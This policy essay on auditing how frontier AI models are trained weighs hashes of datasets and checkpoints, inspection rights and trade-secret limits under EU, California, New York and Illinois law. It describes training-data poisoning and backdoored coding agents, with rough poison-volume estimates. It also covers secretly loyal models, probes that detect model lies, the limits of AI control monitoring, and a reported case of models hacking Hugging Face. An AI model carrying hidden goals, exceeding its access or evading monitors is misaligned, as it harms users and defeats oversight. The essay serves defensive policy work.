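The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models with systemic risk. A signatory does not need independent evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The evaluators should receive the access and information their tests need, which can include relevant training data. They use the data to judge how dangerous the model is, but the code does not ask them to confirm that the company trained the model on those data.

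Most other outside review depends on private agreements. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer can often influence when the review happens, what it covers and what the reviewer may publish.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies change their systems so often. They recommend that every conclusion include the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer apply. For a claim about training, one obvious condition would be that the hash of the weights has not changed.

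OpenAI gave outsiders only limited access after its models hacked Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Goyal and colleagues also report that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, so California's authorities received no official account to compare with the researchers' findings.

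### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues mainly study what an auditor gains from three resources: access to the inside of a model, data (the number of questions the auditor can ask the model) and computing power. In their paper, dated 25 November 2026, they simulated an auditor with a small neural network called a probe. They trained the probe to carry out an audit task, varied the three resources, and ran each combination 64 times.

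At the lowest level of access, the auditor sees only the model's final answer. At the second level, the auditor also sees the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and at the third, the hidden layers as well, which are the intermediate stages of the calculation. The number of adjustable weights in the probe represents computing power.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most | Main result |
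|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Data and computing power | With larger probes, more questions cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10; more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access | A score of about 0.50 from final answers alone; full access added about 0.19 on average |
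| Detect a language model's lies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Access to one hidden layer | A score of 0.90 from 3,000 conversations without hidden layers; 0.92 from 100 conversations with one |

In the last two tasks, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With 3,000 conversations and access to one hidden layer, the lie detector scored 0.98. Each further layer added at most 0.01, so a company might be able to keep most of the model's internals private without weakening that audit much.

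The second task is the closest to an audit of a company that might cheat. The simulated developer substituted plausible responses, and an auditor that saw only final answers did no better than chance, no matter how many questions it asked or how large a probe it used. The hidden layer nearest the input was among the most useful, perhaps because it preserved information about the real input that later layers had lost. This result supports the Commission's decision to include weights and the system's internal state in its rules on evaluations, since access through an ordinary API might have revealed nothing.

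With full access and the most data, the lie detectors averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types. For one new type, they did about as well as guessing on two of the models. An auditor who tests for tampering using known examples of secret loyalties could likewise miss a loyalty of a different kind.

The experiments used only tiny classifiers with five input features and artificially generated training data. A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. None of the tasks involved reconstructing how a developer trained a model, although Goyal and colleagues suggest using the same method to study the value of training data, internal documents and logs. They also cite an earlier auditing exercise in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. That exercise is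 better evidence on tampering, and it suggests that auditors should ask for the training data as well as the model.

### A power to ask and a duty to conclude

A regulator with strong powers may never tell anyone whether a company trained a model as it declared. The AI Office decides which companies to question and what to ask them. It does not have to investigate a company it does not suspect, so the absence of a fine may mean only that the Office did not investigate.

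An auditor who accepts an engagement must either sign a conclusion or explain why the evidence did not allow one. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 gives anyone this task. The Commission's independent experts work on the questions the Commission sets, and the implementing regulation does not require them to sign a public opinion. External evaluators under the code report on risk, and California's Attorney General tries to prove violations.

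The closest the EU comes to a favourable conclusion is a decision to close proceedings, which the Commission makes when it has opened a case and found no grounds for a fine. It can reopen the case later, for instance if the company's information turns out to be incorrect. The decision would mean only that the Commission had not established the particular breach it was investigating, though a company might present it as confirmation of general compliance.

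If someone used the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report the swapped dataset described earlier, which had 300 altered answers, the AI Office could ask the developer for the file's hashes from delivery and from training. If the developer had both, the mismatch between them would confirm the report.

If the developer kept neither hash, the AI Office could ask for the file and read the conversations, but might not be able to prove when someone had changed them. It could close the matter without publishing anything. An auditor hired to attest to the training would have to disclose the missing evidence in the report, or withdraw. Even if the AI Office found all 300 answers, it would have checked one dataset in response to a report, and would have no duty to check the others.

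## Whether these laws should be made to serve audits

A company with no hashes or training logs to show an auditor may have obeyed every rule in force. Lawmakers could change that by requiring records made for auditors. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A covert change to a model's goals could do grave harm.
2. Tests of the finished model may miss the change.
3. Evidence from the training process would help an auditor find it.
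4. The documents that the law now requires do not supply that evidence.
5. Therefore the law should require it.

### The four premises

Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the danger with a story set in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding agent, which then writes subtle security flaws whenever it recognises American software. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies use the code for nine months before anyone notices, and by then nobody can tell which code is safe.

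The story is hypothetical, and the real attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite, on DeepSeek R1, only let users bypass the model's guardrails. They concede that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, and they expect ordinary criminals to find little profit in such attacks. But the coding agent in the story would need only a trigger, and Banerjee and Aarne consider basic backdoors feasible already. Since one model can serve millions of customers, even a small chance of tampering could mean a large expected harm. The expected harm would be much smaller for a model that few people use, which is a good reason to limit any new duty to the largest developers.

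Even if tests may miss a hidden goal, knowing the model's history may not be necessary. Researchers in AI control look for ways to use a model safely without trusting it, mainly by monitoring what it does and restricting what it can do alone. Good monitoring would stop a harmful action whatever its cause. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend this approach, but call it the least developed of the four they examine. Monitoring also works better against some harms than others. A monitor can block a coding agent that tries to send files to a stranger, but a slight preference for one bank's credit cards looks like ordinary advice in any single answer.

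The third premise needs a qualification, because an auditor with complete training records might still not recognise the poison in them. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor at that scale, an attacker would need to plant only about 290 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the data, for enough to get past the filter. An auditor who can't recognise poison could still notice that a company trained on a different file from the one it approved. If the approved file was already poisoned, the records would help mainly after someone noticed the model misbehaving, because investigators would then know what to search for. Banerjee and Aarne consider such a search easier than filtering for every possible attack.

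Many developers surely keep logs and checkpoints for their own use, and a company could dispute the fourth premise by arguing that good records already exist and that the AI Office can demand them. But no rule requires these records, so companies choose what to keep and for how long.

Even if all four premises are true, a statute may not be the best remedy. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST, the US standards institute, to write voluntary security standards, which government buyers could use as a benchmark. Brundage and colleagues suggest using public procurement and insurance to encourage audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

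Voluntary standards would probably work fairly well against a rogue employee or an outside attacker, because an honest company wants to catch them. The standards would do little about executives who ordered the change themselves. A law could help by requiring every large developer to give evidence to an outsider before the developer knows what it might later want to hide. AEI's point is a good reason to keep technical details, such as the choice of hash function, out of the statute and let a regulator update them.

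### Whether the request exceeds the law's purpose

Recital 107 of the AI Act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" and not "technically detailed". The European Commission concluded that details of the specific data and works used for training "would go beyond the requirement" in Article 53(1)(d), so it left them out of the template. If it now added a list of file hashes, a provider could cite that reasoning to challenge the new template.

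The objection seems right about the public summary, which exists to help people such as photographers exercise their rights. A Merkle root fits on one line and arguably adds little technical detail, but a photographer could do nothing with it alone. The objection is much weaker against the technical documentation, which a provider writes to show the AI Office how it trained and tested the model. Hashes would let the AI Office check that account.

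The objection also applies only to what the Commission may do under the present Act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU could amend the Act to give it a new purpose. In California, a duty to record the training of frontier models would fit SB 53's existing aim to the extent that tampering could cause a catastrophe. A duty meant to catch biased product advice would need a broader law.

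### Trade secrets

A developer's mix of data, filters and rewards may be among its most valuable secrets. In the template, the Commission weighed protecting those secrets against people's rights under EU law, and required specific details only where people need them to exercise those rights.

That balance concerned publication, whereas Article 78 of the AI Act covers what authorities learn in confidence. The Commission and everyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep the data secure and delete them once they are no longer needed. A regulator that held hashes for years might breach the duty to delete them unless lawmakers specified how long they are needed.

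The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lets developers redact secrets from what they publish, but requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years. That text contains only what the developer wrote for publication, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to write anything about training data or training steps. The statute also doesn't give outside auditors a right to see the unredacted text.

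Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers. It became the first state to do so on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read the material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The public receives a redacted report.

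This seems a good answer to the objection. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. But restrictions on note-taking could make a long technical audit slow and error-prone, so an auditor of training would need to take away at least hashes and test results.

A rival who obtained a list of a company's document hashes could still hash documents it already had, look for matches in the list, and find out which of them the company had used. The company could prevent this by adding a secret random value to each document before hashing it, and giving the values only to the auditor.

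### Security

Publishing more about training could make tampering easier. In Banerjee and Aarne's story, the attackers first work out how the company filters its data, then write poison that will pass. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping filters secret even from most of the company's own staff. A list of crawled websites could also show an attacker where to plant text.

The usual reply is that companies should disclose the information only to an auditor or regulator, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A government archive of several companies' filters and datasets would attract spies, and any inspector with access could leak it. It would be safer to give the regulator only hashes of the files and leave the files with the company, where an inspector could examine them. Stolen hashes would reveal almost nothing about how to attack a model, but someone who altered them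 could hide tampering or make an honest company look guilty. The regulator should therefore give the company a signed receipt and keep a second copy of the hashes elsewhere.

States may already have a suitable channel for confidential filings. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

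### Cost

Complete records could be impractical. By the earlier estimate, the weights alone would take up 200,000 terabytes for a model with a trillion weights.

An audit could use much less data. Suppose the developer keeps 20 checkpoints of that model. Each needs two terabytes for the weights and perhaps eight more for the optimiser state, so the total is 200 terabytes, a thousandth of the full record. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storage would cost $48,000 a year. Hashing the training data would take little computation. At four bytes per token, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up 60 terabytes, which one processor core could hash in about 17 hours at a gigabyte per second. Images and video would take longer, but the developer could divide the work among many machines.

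Repeating part of the training is the larger expense for an auditor. With 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating one stretch takes about 5% of the original computing, which could cost millions of dollars for a frontier model. If the developer also saved a second checkpoint 100 steps after one of the 20, repeating the stretch between the two would take only 0.1% of the computing. But the developer might then train as declared only during those 100 steps, so the auditor would have to choose some of the stretches during the run, without warning.

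Cost is therefore a strong objection to recording everything but a weak one to recording a few fixed points. Small companies would find the cost harder to bear, which is another reason to limit the duty to large developers.

### False comfort

Brundage and colleagues, who favour audits, worry that AI auditing could become a box-ticking exercise. A company could submit accurate hashes of a poisoned dataset and receive a clean report. Customers might then become less careful, even though the auditor had confirmed only that the dataset had not changed since the company hashed it.

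Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone tampered with a model, and an audit passes every honest company along with half of those whose models someone tampered with. A pass then lowers the probability of tampering from 1% to about 0.5%. That reduction is useful, but a bank that stopped monitoring the model because of the pass could end up less safe than before.

Good rules can reduce this risk but not remove it. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Even so, many people will read only the word "passed". This is probably the hardest of the five objections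 to answer, and it is a reason to prefer a narrow statement about specific records over a general certificate of integrity.

### What regulators could change without a new statute

| Route | What it could add | What it could not add |
|---|---|---|
| Revised EU template | A separate section on post-training | Details of individual files, if the Commission's reading of "summary" is right |
| Revised Code of Practice | Hashes of datasets, and of weights that a provider offers only online | Duties for companies that do not sign |
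| Delegated act on Annexes XI and XII | Hashes as required content of the technical documentation | A right of access for private auditors |
| EU harmonised standard | A common method for keeping and hashing records | A duty to follow the standard |
| California's yearly recommendations | Proposals to change which models and developers the law covers | Any new record or report |
| New York regulations | Additional reports to the state | Probably not inspections or independent audits |

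The Commission has promised to review the template where necessary. It could use a review to add a question about which data providers used in post-training. This would help an auditor decide where to look, although the answers would still only describe the data.

Revising the Code could be more useful, because its documentation form already suggests a hash for downloadable models. Extending that field to datasets and to models offered online would be a small change. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage reviews of codes as standards develop. But a company that disliked the new fields could leave the Code and show its compliance in another way.

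The Commission could bind companies that don't sign by adopting a delegated act. Article 53(6) lets it amend Annexes XI and XII this way "in light of evolving technological developments". Annex XI already covers the origin and curation of training data, so the Commission could argue that hashes only make existing information more exact. It could also add the hash of the model file to Annex XII, so that downstream companies could check their downloads. The European Parliament or the Council could block the delegated act. Providers of exempt open-source models would not have to comply, and other providers would still hand over their documentation only on request. A duty to lodge hashes during training would therefore probably require amending the AI Act itself.

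Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, which is not the case for a provider that follows the Code of Practice. A standard on training records could settle practical questions, such as how to hash a dataset that changes during training, but companies could still comply by other means.

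California has less room to require training records under its current law. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, due from January 2027, concern only the law's definitions. If the legislature adopted them, they might change how many companies must publish the same documents, but only a new statute could add training records.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) does not require developers to undergo an audit or keep training records, but it does require a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. SB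 53 omits "in detail", so New York's frameworks may contain more specific promises for an auditor to test.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that may consider further reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency, a power California's regulator lacks. The office could try to use this power to collect hashes of training data and checkpoints. Developers might object that such a rule goes beyond the law's purpose, since the law, like SB 53, is mainly about catastrophic risk. From 2028 the office will also recommend updates to any part of the law. It may need time to build expertise, because Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

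Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, assess its internal controls in detail, and sign the report. None of those rules requires training records. But a developer must follow its own framework, so if it promised in that framework to hash every dataset, the auditor would have to consider whether it had done so. The auditor might also test the controls that protect unreleased weights. These checks are the closest that Illinois, California or New York comes to an audit of training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template, which should make it easier for California and New York to copy the audit clause.

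A federal law could override these state rules. In June 2026, sponsors released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Such a freeze could delay the first Illinois audits if Congress passed it in 2027.

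Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its models (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to tell the department within 72 hours. Hashim, in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

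Regular audits would bring independent experts into the companies, but those experts could attest to how a model was trained only if the company had kept suitable records. Requiring audits would therefore work much better if the law also required companies to keep such records.

### A minimal addition

For the largest models, lawmakers could require developers to submit hashes confidentially during training and to sign a statement that their records are complete. They could also give inspectors the right to examine the underlying files.

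The developer would lodge hashes with the regulator at fixed points:

- **Before pre-training:** the dataset, the training code and the settings.
- **Before each stage of post-training:** the same items, plus any grading models, rubrics and practice environments.
- **After each stage:** the resulting checkpoint and, for reinforcement learning, the log of answers and scores.
- **Before release:** the file that customers will use. The developer would do this again whenever it loaded new weights under the same name.

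A model with one stage of pre-training and ten of post-training would need about two dozen filings, each perhaps a page long. If the developer changed the data halfway through a stage, it would submit a new hash before continuing. The developer would also keep the files for a set period, since a hash is of little use without the file.

At release, a senior officer would sign a statement such as "Apart from the exceptions listed, these hashes cover every dataset, program and model that shaped the released weights." The signature would not prove that the hashes were complete, but if someone later found an undeclared stage, the company could not claim that it had never been asked. The law should also require the officer to make reasonable enquiries before signing. Otherwise, an officer who avoided learning about a hidden dataset could claim to have signed in good faith.

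The inspector, who could be a regulator or an accredited auditor, should be free to open whichever files they choose, repeat short stretches of training, check the weights on the company's servers against the lodged hash, and interview staff. In the EU, the Commission could probably do much of this under its existing powers, but a private auditor could not insist on any of it.

| Addition | Parts of the claim it would support | What it would leave open |
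|---|---|---|
| Hashes of datasets | Data; timing | Whether someone had altered the data before the first hash |
| Hashes of code, settings and graders | Steps and settings; timing | Whether the company actually ran them |
| Hashes of checkpoints and the released file | Link to the weights; timing | Whether the declared steps lead from one checkpoint to the next |
| Signed statement | Completeness | Whether the statement is true |
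| Right of inspection | All six, including approval | Anything outside the inspector's sample, and any record the company never made |

An auditor would have the least evidence about approval, because a hash doesn't show who authorised a file. Lawmakers could easily fix part of this by requiring each filing to name the people who approved the items in it.

In the earlier example of the 20,000 purchased conversations, the inspector could detect the swap from the lodged hash only if the swap happened after the filing. If it happened before, the developer would unknowingly lodge the hash of the altered file, and the inspector would also need the supplier's copy.

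The chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model could file everything correctly, including the hash of the 5,000 conversations. But the company could not later replace the conversations with harmless ones, because the replacements would not match the hash the regulator already held.
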